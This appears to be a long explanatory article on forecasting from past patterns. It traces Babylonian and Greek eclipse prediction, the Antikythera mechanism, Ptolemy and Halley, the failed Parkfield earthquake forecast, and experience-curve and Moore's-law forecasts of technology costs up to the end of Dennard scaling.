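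Like the lunar list, the solar list needed revision. Astronomers typically used it for two to five saroses between adjustments, which they usually made by inserting an extra run of 47 months. They often did this a few saroses later than was ideal by modern calculation. Steele suggests that the revision of the lunar list around 110 BCE was unnecessary for lunar eclipses, and that astronomers made it only because they were revising the solar list.

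### Eclipses that "passed by"

Babylonian scribes recorded most of their unsuccessful solar eclipse predictions in one of two ways. If they expected the eclipse to occur while the Sun was below the horizon, they generally used a phrase that translates as "which passed by". If they expected it in daylight, they wrote that they had watched for it and not seen it.

A predicted eclipse that "passed by" did not test the forecast, since nobody could have seen it. One that observers watched for and did not see did test it, but the result was hard to interpret. Clouds might have hidden the eclipse. The predicted time might have been two hours off, so that an eclipse expected just after sunrise had ended before dawn. The Moon might have missed the Sun as seen from Babylon but covered it for people a thousand kilometres to the north. Or there might have been no eclipse anywhere. An observer in a single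 city could rule out clouds but could not easily tell which of the other explanations was right. Lunar predictions are much easier to check, because a substantial lunar eclipse is visible wherever the Moon is up and the sky is clear.

Reports from distant cities would have helped only someone who knew how to compare them. *The Saros cycle and Edmond Halley*, a teaching page from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, suggests that Babylonian astronomers thought the Earth was flat and probably did not understand that the time of day depends on longitude. If so, they had no obvious way to tell that an eclipse at noon in one place and an eclipse in mid-afternoon in another were the same event.

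The misses still contained some usable information. From northern latitudes, parallax usually makes the Moon appear further south than it is. This brings it closer to the Sun if it is really passing a little to the north, and further away if it is passing to the south. Someone who sorted a few centuries of solar predictions by the Moon's side of the node would have found, without knowing why, that the northern ones produced visible eclipses more often. The pattern would have emerged slowly, because successive eclipses in a series come about eight hours later in the day, so each row of the list gives only one or two daylight tests in 54 years. Historians have not found this sorting in Babylonian texts, but a Greek device described below uses it.

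### The Thales story

Herodotus, writing about a century and a half after the event, said that Thales of Miletus foretold an eclipse that stopped a battle between the Lydians and the Medes. Historians usually identify this eclipse as the total solar eclipse of 28 May 585 BCE. If Thales had predicted it by a method, it would be the earliest known forecast of a solar eclipse at a particular place.

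No known method of the time could have supported Thales's prediction. Babylonian astronomers could list new moons when a solar eclipse was possible, but they couldn't tell whether one would be visible in Anatolia. Herodotus says Thales named only the year, whereas a saros list gives particular months. Such a list has about two possibilities every year, so it would have given no reason to single out 585 BCE. On average, any one place sees a total solar eclipse about once in 375 years. Thales may have heard of eclipse possibilities and been lucky, or later storytellers may have credited a famous sage with a prediction he never made. Either way, the story is poor evidence that anyone could predict local eclipses in the sixth century BCE.

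### The Antikythera mechanism

There is much better evidence for Greek use of the saros. In 1901 divers recovered corroded pieces of a bronze machine from an ancient shipwreck off the island of Antikythera. Jones (2020), in *The Epoch Dates of the Antikythera Mechanism*, dates the wreck to about 60 BCE from its coins and pottery. The machine's gears drove pointers for the Sun, the Moon, several calendars and, on the lower back, eclipses.

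*Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) explains how someone would have used the mechanism to look up eclipses. The user turned it until its calendar dials reached the month of interest. A pointer on the back then stood at one of 223 cells on a four-turn spiral, one for each lunar month of the saros. About fifty cells carried a short inscription, which researchers call a glyph, and the rest were blank. The letter Σ, for *Selene*, marked a lunar eclipse, and Η, for *Helios*, marked a solar one. Other letters gave the hour and marked lunar eclipses by day and solar eclipses by night, which the user would not see. The glyph for month 78, for example, gives a solar eclipse in the first hour after dawn. It also has an index letter, which led the user to a text beside the dial about the eclipse's size, colour and direction.

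The glyphs therefore accounted for the hour of the eclipse, and the dial also made some allowance for latitude. Freeth and Jones both reconstruct 38 lunar predictions but only 28 solar ones, and researchers link the missing ten to parallax. In Freeth's reconstruction, the designer kept a solar eclipse if the new moon was within about 16 degrees of the node on the northern side or about 6 degrees on the southern side. Freeth adjusted these limits until they reproduced the surviving glyphs, so the match does not confirm the exact values. Carman and Evans propose a simpler procedure, in which the designer started with a complete Babylonian-style list and removed the southernmost eclipses from groups of related ones. Either procedure would have removed the predictions least likely to succeed in the Mediterranean.

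The texts beside the dial were less successful. They gave each solar eclipse a size and a direction as if these were the same everywhere, although both depend on where the observer is relative to the Moon's shadow. Freeth says the system works much better for lunar eclipses, and suspects that the designer conceived it for those and added the solar texts for completeness. No lunar texts survive to confirm this.

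### The date and accuracy of the eclipse dial

Researchers have tried to date the dial by finding a saros whose eclipses match it. Carman and Evans recount that Freeth and colleagues tried this in 2008 and found either no possible starting date or more than a hundred, depending on whether they counted faint penumbral eclipses. In 2014 Freeth, and separately Carman and Evans, concluded that the dial begins with the full moon of 12 May 205 BCE. Freeth used a model of changing month lengths, while Carman and Evans eliminated candidates one by one using the pattern of glyphs, the Moon's distance and the eclipse times.

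Freeth thinks the solar glyphs come from a non-Babylonian arrangement of groups (8-8-8-7-7), while Carman and Evans find seven Babylonian-style arrangements that also fit. Carman and Evans would be surprised if the machine was made long before or after 205 BCE. Freeth accepts that it could be later, and Jones argues that a designer as late as about 60 BCE could have chosen the early starting date because several calendar and lunar cycles lined up neatly then.

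Their accuracy figures differ partly because they measure different things. Carman and Evans compared the dial's times with real eclipses and found typical errors of 1.32 hours for lunar eclipses and 3.32 hours for solar ones. These figures cover 18 eclipses and leave out four outliers, which makes the dial look somewhat more accurate than it was. Freeth's figures of 1.4 and 1.9 hours are the differences between the dial's times and his own reconstruction of how the designer calculated them, so they measure how well the reconstruction fits the dial rather than how well the dial predicted eclipses.

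Carman and Evans also tried to reconstruct the calculation. Their best version corrects average eclipse times for the changing speeds of the Sun and Moon. It comes within 1.76 hours of the dial, whereas the dial's typical error against the real eclipses is 2.52 hours. They conclude that the designer calculated the times instead of copying observations. Some of this closer match is to be expected because they adjusted three constants to fit the dial. A geometrical theory fitted almost as well as Babylonian-style arithmetic, so they could not rule it out.

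### The triple saros

A small dial inside the spiral corrected the hours for later saroses. It had three sectors, one apparently blank and the others marked 8 and 16. The user read the time directly from the glyph during the first saros, added eight hours during the second, and added sixteen during the third. After three saroses the extra hours came to a full day, and the pointer returned to the blank sector. Greek astronomers called this triple period of 54 years the *exeligmos*. *The Initial Calibration Date of the Antikythera Mechanism* (2022) describes how the path of a solar eclipse lies a little further north or south each time.

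The correction treats the saros as exactly 6,585⅓ days long. The true average excess over whole days is about 7 hours 43 minutes, so the predicted times become about 17 minutes later relative to the real eclipses with each saros. That hardly matters at first, since individual saroses vary in length by much more. But by 61 BCE, eight saroses after 205 BCE, the predicted times would have been more than two hours late on average, and the list of eclipses would have drifted by about four degrees relative to the node. Babylonian astronomers could revise their list after a few saroses, but the mechanism's list was cut into bronze and could not easily be changed.

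The same small remainders limit how closely an eclipse returns to its starting place. According to UNLV, a total eclipse at noon in one place is followed one triple saros later by another nearby, close to noon. But the triple saros is 52 minutes short of a whole number of days, which moves the eclipse about 13 degrees east. Three half-degree shifts relative to the node also move the Moon's shadow north or south by about 850 km on average. The track of a total eclipse is usually less than 300 km wide, so a city that sees totality will usually see only a partial eclipse 54 years later.

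### Ptolemy's calculation

By the first century CE, someone in Rome may have been able to forecast a solar eclipse for the city. Steel quotes the historian Cassius Dio, who says the emperor Claudius announced the eclipse of 45 CE in advance because it fell on his birthday and he feared a disturbance. Claudius gave the eclipse's time and size and explained its cause. Dio wrote more than a century and a half later and does not explain how anyone calculated the eclipse.

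A full method for predicting solar eclipses survives in the *Almagest*, which the astronomer Ptolemy wrote at Alexandria in the second century CE. Ptolemy first worked out the Moon's distance from its parallax, the difference between the Moon's measured height in the sky and the height he calculated for an observer at the Earth's centre.

His model was badly wrong about the distance of the half Moon. It put the half Moon as close as 34 Earth radii, where it would look almost twice as wide as at its furthest. At new and full moon, however, the model's distances ran from about 54 to 64 Earth radii, close to the modern averages of 57 at perigee and 64 at apogee. Eclipses happen only at those phases, so the error had little effect on eclipse forecasts.

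Ptolemy used parallax to work out which new moons could produce an eclipse in the inhabited lands he knew, from Meroë in modern Sudan to the mouth of the Dnieper.

- The Sun and Moon appear to touch when their centres are about 33 arcminutes apart.
- Across those lands, parallax can move the Moon up to 58 arcminutes south but only 8 north. The Moon's true position can therefore be up to 33 + 58 = 91 arcminutes north of the Sun's path, or 33 + 8 = 41 south of it, and still produce an eclipse.
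- The Moon's orbit crosses the Sun's path at about 5 degrees, so each arcminute away from that path corresponds to about 11.5 along the orbit. This turns the two limits into 17°26′ and 7°52′ from the node.
- Sideways parallax adds another 15 and 30 arcminutes respectively.

The resulting limits are 17°41′ on the northern side and 8°22′ on the southern side, as Carman and Evans quote them from the *Almagest*. Applying them to a list of 38 new moons leaves about 29, close to the 28 on the Antikythera dial. Ptolemy also gave limits three degrees wider for calculations with the Moon's average position, which would leave about 33. This suggests that the dial's designer had a similar idea, though perhaps not the same numbers.

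These limits only narrow down the candidates. To forecast an eclipse for one city, Ptolemy first calculated when the Sun and Moon would line up as seen from the Earth's centre and converted this to the city's local time. From the hour and the city's latitude he found the Moon's height in the sky, and from that its parallax. Parallax changes the moment at which the two bodies appear closest, so he corrected the time and worked out the parallax again. Finally, he compared the apparent distance between the centres, *d*, with the apparent radii of the Sun and Moon. In modern notation, the fraction of the Sun's diameter that the Moon covers in a partial eclipse is

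(Sun's radius + Moon's radius − *d*) / (2 × Sun's radius).

Suppose the Sun and Moon both have an apparent radius of 16 arcminutes, and the Moon's true position is 50 arcminutes north of the Sun. In a city where parallax shifts the Moon 50 arcminutes south, the centres coincide and the eclipse is central. Where parallax shifts it only 30 arcminutes, the centres are 20 arcminutes apart and the Moon covers 12/32, or 38%, of the Sun's diameter. Where parallax shifts it 10 arcminutes, there is no eclipse. Ptolemy's method gives each city its own forecast, whereas a saros count gives all three the same one. His method also works for a city with no eclipse records.

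### Halley's map of the 1715 eclipse

In 1715 Edmond Halley published a map of the path he expected the Moon's shadow to take across England during the eclipse of 3 May (22 April in the calendar England then used). He calculated the path using Isaac Newton's explanation of the Moon's motion by gravity. People could use the map to see whether to expect totality in their own town. Halley published it before the eclipse partly for the same reason as Claudius, so that the sudden darkness would not frighten people who might take it as an omen.

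Halley's predicted time was wrong by about four minutes, and his path was off by about 20 miles. Babylonian predictions of solar eclipses were typically wrong by about two hours and gave no location. Most of Halley's error came from imperfect tables of the Moon's position. He had asked people around the country to time the total darkness, which lasts longer nearer the centre of the path, and he used their reports to correct his map. He then published the corrected path together with a forecast for the eclipse of 1724.

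Halley also found a new use for the saros, which was to correct the remaining errors in his lunar tables. These errors depended mostly on the relative positions of the Sun, the Moon, the node and the perigee. Since the saros nearly restores those positions, he expected the errors to recur after 223 months too. After he became Astronomer Royal in 1720, he set out to observe the Moon through an entire saros, so that astronomers could use the errors from one cycle to correct predictions for the next.

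## The Parkfield earthquake forecast

Parkfield is a tiny town beside the San Andreas fault in central California. Six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck that stretch of the fault between 1857 and 1966, about 22 years apart on average. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) forecast the next one for about the start of 1988, with 95% confidence that it would come before 1993. The next earthquake of that size struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004.

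William Bakun and Allan Lindh worked for the US Geological Survey, and other experts took their forecast seriously. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* notes that the forecast was the first earthquake prediction the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had approved. It also helped make Parkfield the site of a large monitoring experiment.

The period between Parkfield earthquakes was about as long as a saros, but there was much less evidence for it. Babylonian astronomers could check their scheme every few months, whereas seismologists could test the Parkfield pattern only about once in a generation.

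### Five intervals

*The occupation of a box as a toy model*, which uses the sequence to test a simple simulation, gives the exact dates.

| Earthquake | Years since the last |
|---|---|
| 9 January 1857 | – |
| 2 February 1881 | 24.07 |
| 3 March 1901 | 20.08 |
| 10 March 1922 | 21.02 |
| 8 June 1934 | 12.25 |
| 28 June 1966 | 32.05 |
| 28 September 2004 | 38.25 |

Bakun and Lindh called the five intervals known in 1985 "remarkably uniform" and gave their mean as 21.9 ± 3.1 years. The 3.1 years is the uncertainty of the mean. Single intervals vary much more, with a standard deviation of 7.2 years, mainly because of the 12-year and 32-year gaps on either side of the 1934 earthquake.

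To get a narrower forecast, Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6 and fitted a straight line to their dates:

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × *n*.

The fit left out the 1934 earthquake but kept its place in the numbering, so the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 counted as two ordinary cycles. The other five dates all lie within about a year and a half of the line, while 1934 lies ten years before it. For the seventh earthquake (*n* = 7), the line gives early 1988.

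The table below repeats the calculation with the exact dates, first without the 1934 earthquake and then with it. The last row adds the average interval to 1966 instead of fitting a line.

| Method | Central date | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Line without 1934 | 1988.0 | late 1982 to early 1993 |
| Line with 1934 | 1983.2 | mid-1966 to late 1999 |
| Average of all five intervals | 1988.4 | mid-1966 to early 2010 |

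Leaving out one earthquake made the range about a third as wide. The choice of method mattered too, because fitting a line through the dates assumes a fixed timetable, in which a late earthquake does not delay the next. Eclipses follow such a timetable because an eclipse does not affect the Moon's motion. But an earthquake changes the stress on its fault, so a delay in one may delay later ones too. The last row allows for this, and only its range includes 2004. All three ranges assume normally distributed errors, which five or six data points are too few to confirm.

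### The case for an exception

Bakun and Lindh had a physical reason for setting 1934 aside. Deep below Parkfield, the two sides of the fault slide past each other at about 3.5 cm a year, while a patch about 25 km long nearer the surface stays stuck or nearly stuck. Stress builds on the patch until it slips. In their model, the stress rises at a constant rate, every earthquake releases the same amount, and the patch must break when the stress reaches a fixed limit.

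In this model, an earthquake can come early if something triggers it, but it can't come late. An early earthquake releases the usual amount of stress from a lower starting level, so the next one takes longer to build up and the sequence returns to schedule. This fits the short gap before the 1934 earthquake and the long gap after it. A magnitude 5 shock about 3 km away may have triggered the 1934 earthquake, which followed 55 hours later.

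The forecast date still came from the pattern of past earthquakes. The causal model mainly served to justify excluding the 1934 earthquake, the one that didn't fit the pattern, and Bakun and Lindh devised that justification after seeing the data. They acknowledged that they didn't know why a trigger had caused an early earthquake only in 1934, and that such events might be statistical fluctuations.

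They were also more cautious about the odds than the headline figure suggests. In a note at the end of the paper, they described the significance of the 95% interval as "extremely limited" because of the small sample. A separate analysis of long-term probabilities gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. If earthquakes at Parkfield simply happened at random at their average rate, the chance would be

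1 − e^(−8.2/21.9) = 31%,

where 8.2 is the number of years from the start of 1985 to the end of the window.

### Savage's criticism

James Savage, also of the Geological Survey, objected before the window closed. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991), he argued that the forecast depended on an ad hoc explanation of the 1934 earthquake, and that a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20, for 1985 to 1993.

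In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* (1993), Savage argued that a one-sided limit would have been more appropriate than the forecast's two-sided 95% window around 1988. The window included more than two years that had already passed without an earthquake when Bakun and Lindh published, so the earthquake could miss it only by coming late. The one-sided limit expired in October 1991. Savage's main complaint was that the forecasters had ignored simpler explanations of the sequence, including ones that kept the 1934 event. Savage argued that even an earthquake in the near future would fit those explanations better than theirs.

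The miss counts more heavily against a forecast of 95% than against one of 67%. Under random timing, the chance of no earthquake by spring 1993 was 69%. A 95% forecast implied a 5% chance of that outcome, so the miss favours random timing by about 14 to 1. A 67% forecast implied a 33% chance, which reduces the ratio to about 2 to 1. The failure was therefore mostly overconfidence, and it doesn't prove that Parkfield earthquakes have no regularity.

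### The earthquake of 2004

The earthquake came more than eleven years after the window closed. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and stayed within the expected section of the fault, so Bakun and Lindh had been right about the place and the approximate size. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, call it the best recorded earthquake up to that time, because the instruments installed for the forecast were still running.

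Several details of the forecast were wrong besides the date. Bakun and Lindh expected the break to start at the north-western end of the section, as it had in 1966. According to the California seismic network CISN, the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes all broke from north-west to south-east, but the 2004 one started at the south-eastern end and ran north-west. A magnitude 5 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main shock in both 1934 and 1966, but there was none in 2004, and the instruments picked up no other clear warning.

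Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, gave the forecast little credit even for what it got right, because they judged it too vague to count as a proper prediction and thought an earthquake of the same general description was reasonably likely to happen there by chance. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884–2011, R.I.P.*, pointed out that any event between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 km would have matched at least some of the published descriptions.

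Kagan and colleagues were also challenging the broader idea of the "characteristic earthquake", which holds that a section of fault keeps producing nearly identical earthquakes at fairly regular intervals. If this were true of Parkfield, it should have more magnitude 6 earthquakes than the usual relation between large and small ones implies. They found no such surplus in the instrumental record from 1967 to 2005, but this is a weak test because the record contains only one magnitude 6 earthquake. They had stronger evidence from the whole Pacific rim, where forecasts that assumed sections with no recent large earthquake were due for one did worse than forecasts that assumed random timing.

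Harris and Arrowsmith report that Bakun and other researchers still thought the timing of the Parkfield earthquakes might not be random, while Jackson and Kagan suggested that the apparent pattern comes from selecting earthquakes by magnitude in advance.

A calculation shows why both positions were reasonable. If earthquakes strike at random, five successive intervals will be as regular as those from 1857 to 1966 only about 1.5% of the time. Adding the 38-year interval barely changes this figure, because the average rises along with the spread. This would be fair evidence of regularity if seismologists had chosen the fault in advance, but they singled out Parkfield because its record looked regular. Among 45 faults with random earthquakes and five intervals each, at least one has about a 50% chance of looking as regular as Parkfield did.

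### Steady stress, irregular release

The plates move steadily, which is a reason to expect regular earthquakes. Harris and Arrowsmith review two simple models that forecast earthquakes from the steady loading of a fault, and both failed at Parkfield.

The time-predictable model assumes that a fault breaks at a fixed level of stress. The wait after an earthquake depends on how far the fault slipped, because the plates must make up that distance before it breaks again. With Bakun and Lindh's figures of 60 cm of slip and 2.8 cm of loading a year, the wait is 60 / 2.8, or about 21 years. Ground measurements showed that the plates had made up the 1966 slip long before the 2004 earthquake.

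The slip-predictable model assumes instead that each earthquake releases all the strain built up since the last. After 38 years of strain building up at 2.8 cm a year, the fault should have slipped by more than a metre and produced an earthquake larger than magnitude 6. It did neither, even counting the slow slip that followed, which released about as much strain as the earthquake itself. Great earthquakes in the region, such as the magnitude 7.9 event of 1857, probably account for most of the missing slip.

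Neighbouring earthquakes also change the stress on a fault. In May 1983 a large earthquake struck near Coalinga, about 40 km from Parkfield, and Bakun and Lindh wrote that they did not know how it would affect their forecast. According to later studies, it delayed the Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years, too little to explain why the earthquake did not come until 2004. Another proposal is that the great earthquakes of 1857 and 1906 disturbed the timing of Parkfield earthquakes for decades. That could account for the long intervals after 1934, but not easily for the short one that ended that year.

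Friction also varies along the fault. The fault creeps almost continuously north-west of Parkfield and is locked to the south-east, and the earthquakes happen in the transition zone. The 2004 earthquake probably began in an area less than 30 m across. A forecaster would need to know the fault's stress and strength at that scale, several kilometres underground, to predict which small slip will grow into a magnitude 6 earthquake.

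### Regular and irregular faults

Longer records have since made regular cycles look less common. In *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones*, Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues (2026) studied mud layers that formed in Lake Rara, in western Nepal, when strong shaking sent sediment sliding down the slopes. A 4-metre core contained 50 such layers from the past 6,000 years. They measured the regularity of the intervals with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is 0 for perfectly regular intervals and about 1 for random events. It was 0.90 for Lake Rara, compared with 0.33 for the five Parkfield intervals known in 1985.

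They also compared records from around the world and found that those with few earthquakes tended to look periodic, while those with many looked random or clustered. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because the coefficient tends to be low when calculated from only a few intervals. The lake in Nepal registers strong shaking from any fault within reach, and several regular faults recorded together can look random, so the Nepal result does not rule out a regular cycle on one short section of a fault.

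Earthquakes on a single fault can be irregular too. In March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar broke about 510 km of the fairly smooth Sagaing fault. In *The 2025 Mw7.7 Mandalay, Myanmar, earthquake reveals complex earthquake cycle*, Antoine, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) concluded that earthquakes there cluster in time and that the sections that break together vary. Jean-Philippe Avouac, a member of the team, says in Caltech's *Imaging and Modeling of Myanmar Quake Gives Clues about Behavior* that one earthquake can release more than the slip deficit built up since the last. He considers historical records generally far too short to reveal recurrence patterns, and favours physical simulations tuned to observations.

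Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, find that most of what is predictable about the time and place of earthquakes comes from clustering and from differences in the background rate between regions. The standard model of clustering gives the expected rate of earthquakes at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ κ(*m*ᵢ) *g*(*t* − *t*ᵢ).

Here μ is the background rate, and each past earthquake adds a term that grows with its magnitude *m*ᵢ and fades with the time since it struck. An earthquake therefore makes another more likely for a while. The idea of a cycle implies instead that a fault is least likely to break just after it has broken.

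Some faults do come close to a cycle. On the Gofar fault, under the Pacific about 1,000 miles off Ecuador, magnitude 6 earthquakes have struck nearly the same places every five to six years for at least three decades, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Researchers help solve mystery of clockwork-like earthquake system deep beneath the Pacific* (2026). Gong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable seismic cycles result from structural rupture barriers on oceanic transform faults*, used seafloor instruments to study two barriers that together have stopped about 15 of these earthquakes from spreading farther along the fault.

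In the barriers the fault splits into several strands, and seawater fills the damaged rock between them. When a rupture reaches a barrier, the rock expands and the water pressure in its pores drops, which clamps the fault and stops the rupture from spreading. Each section is therefore largely isolated from its neighbours and can build up and release stress on its own schedule.

At five to six years per cycle, three decades covers only five or six cycles for any one section, about as many as Parkfield had in 1985. The case for Gofar is better because several sections repeat and researchers have identified a mechanism that keeps the sections separate. Even so, *A model of the earthquake cycle along the Gofar oceanic transform faults* reports three departures from the regular pattern in those 30 years.

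## Exponential trends in chips and other technologies

The eclipse and earthquake forecasts predicted when an event would happen again, but forecasts of technology often extrapolate a trend, such as a falling price or a rising number of transistors on a chip. These forecasts are easier to test because a price record adds a new result every year, while seismologists got one result from Parkfield in a generation. Researchers can also pool the records of dozens of technologies.

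### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, studied how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it to 1975. The number had been doubling every year, and ten more doublings from about 64 gave 65,000. In a passage quoted in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*, Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason for it to change for at least ten years.

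In 1975 Moore reported that the number of components on a chip had roughly doubled every year, as he had predicted. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years, and according to WikiChip he thought the trend would reach its limits around 1985. It lasted much longer. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) calculated a doubling time of 1.96 years for Intel's leading processors from 1971 to the Pentium 4.

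Researchers also use "Moore's law" in a broader sense, for any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law is older and leaves time out. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time cumulative production, the total number built so far, doubled. As a formula,

cost = *a* × (cumulative production)^(−*w*),

so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimate *w* at 0.38 for solar panels, 0.85 for transistors and 0.24 for beer. Their costs therefore fell by about 23%, 44% and 15% per doubling. (AI researchers fit curves of the same type to the errors of language models.)

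Both laws began as observed trends, and explanations came later. The economist Kenneth Arrow published an influential account of learning by doing in 1962, 26 years after Wright's study, and Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out the physics of shrinking transistors in 1974, nine years after Moore's article. The cause of Wright's law is still uncertain. Producers may learn from experience, but larger factories and research spending also cut costs. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because a lower price attracts more buyers and so increases production.

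Moore's law also influenced the trend it described, because chip companies used it to plan their research, as *The real cost of sequencing* points out. A chip company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has a strong reason to do the same, whereas predicting an eclipse has no effect on whether it happens.

### Backtests on dozens of technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested both laws on 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer and computer memory, by making forecasts from many different dates in each record. Each record had 10 to 39 years of annual data.

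Nagy and colleagues tested six forecasting formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Another formula, which combined the two laws, fitted the past well but forecast so poorly that they dropped it from the comparison.

Nagy and colleagues measured forecast error by the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost, which rose steadily by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of a factor of about five.

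The two laws nearly tie even though one depends on time and the other on production. Devendra Sahal proposed the explanation in 1979: cumulative production itself tends to grow exponentially. When it grows at a steady exponential rate, the two laws give the same forecast. In the data that Lafond and colleagues used, cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years while their price fell by about 11% a year. The price therefore fell by about 23% per doubling, the same figure that Wright's law gives.

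Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with a different statistical method, and again Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the actual future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. An earlier test by Stephan Alberth had found Wright's law much better, but Lafond and colleagues' results agree more closely with those of Nagy and colleagues.

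If production suddenly sped up, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in cost, while Moore's law would predict that cost keeps falling at the same rate. The database contains too few such cases to decide between them. The backtests therefore support the forecast that solar panels will get cheaper if production keeps growing as before, but they are weak evidence that a government can make panels cheaper by subsidizing extra production.

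### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for how wrong such a forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a cost that falls unusually far one year starts the next year from that lower level.

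The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. To forecast τ years ahead, they multiply this average by τ and add the product to the latest value. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

- **Future shocks.** Each of the next τ years brings a new shock with variance σ². The variances of independent shocks add up, which gives τσ².
- **A wrong estimate of the drift.** Past shocks distort the average of *m* changes, and its variance is σ²/*m*. Multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/*m*.

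Past and future shocks are independent, so the total variance of the error is

σ²(τ + τ²/*m*).

With six yearly changes, the typical error is √(2 + 4/6) ≈ 1.6σ two years ahead and √(6 + 36/6) ≈ 3.5σ six years ahead. Future shocks and uncertainty about the true drift contribute equally when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the drift. A longer record reduces this part of the error but not the part from future shocks.

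Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all, basing each on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess error to correlated noise. If an unusually good year tends to follow another good year, the shocks add up instead of cancelling out. The average of a few past changes is also less reliable, because all of them may come from the same good or bad run. They matched the actual errors by assuming a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's shock and the next. When the trend is estimated from six yearly changes, this correlation raises the typical error to about 1.9σ two years ahead and 4.5σ six years ahead.

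They chose the correlation to fit the errors, so the good match is not independent confirmation. The average correlation they estimated from the price records was lower. Both formulas also take σ as known, but a forecaster with only a few years of data must estimate it and should allow for still larger errors.

The table below applies the 4.5σ figure to three of their technologies, using their estimates of drift and noise. Each forecast is for six years ahead and is based on six yearly changes.

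| Technology | Expected fall in cost | Typical error, either way |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Factor of 20 | Factor of 2.9 |
| Solar panels | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.0 |
| Primary aluminium | Factor of 1.1 | Factor of 1.4 |

The trend for transistors is much larger than the error, but the typical error for solar panels is about as large as the expected fall in price, so even the direction of the price is uncertain. More data reduces this uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast solar panel prices in 2030. Their central forecast works out at about 15 cents per watt, down from 82 cents in 2013, with a typical error of a factor of 2.8. They put the chance of a price above the 2013 level at about 5%.

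Forecasts improved as *m* rose to 16, which suggests that rates of improvement are fairly stable. For forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although few technologies had records long enough for this test. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break abruptly, but conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Still, accuracy averaged over many technologies does little to help someone who relies on one whose trend breaks.

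### The end of rising clock speeds

A processor's clock sets the pace at which it executes instructions. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, ran at up to 740 kHz in 1971, according to *CPU DB* by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues. Gelsinger, who worked at Intel, reported that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the decade before 2001, a doubling time of about 21 months.

Past forecasts of processor speed had been too cautious. In 1989 Intel extrapolated 20 years of data and predicted that processors in 2000 would run at over 250 MHz. By August 2001 it was selling a 2 GHz chip, and Otellini (2001) told a conference in *Keynote Transcript* that the same design would eventually reach 10 GHz. Gelsinger predicted a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Markoff (2002) reported in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* that by February of that year Intel had run part of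 a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory.

Clock speeds then stopped rising. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) dates the slowdown in single-processor performance to about 2004, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives 2007 as the year clock speeds levelled off. Even the unusually fast IBM Power 6 ran at only 4.7 GHz. Gelsinger's transistor forecast was much more accurate, and chips went on to contain billions of transistors.

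The cause was heat. Dennard's 1974 paper had shown that engineers could shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, typically about 1.4 per generation, without making the chip hotter:

- Twice as many transistors fit in the same area (1.4²).
- Each one can switch 1.4 times as often.
- Each switch uses about 2.8 times less energy (1.4³), because the energy depends on the transistor's capacitance, which falls by 1.4, and on the square of the voltage.

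The heat from each square millimetre stays the same, since 2 × 1.4 / 2.8 = 1. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, and it gave them more transistors and a faster clock in every generation for the same power.

It ended because chipmakers could not lower the voltage much below 1 volt. A transistor turns off by raising an energy barrier against the electrons, but some electrons always have enough energy to cross it. Lower voltages require a lower barrier, and each 26-millivolt reduction in the barrier nearly triples the leakage current. The insulating layer inside the transistor also began to leak once it was less than about seven atoms thick.

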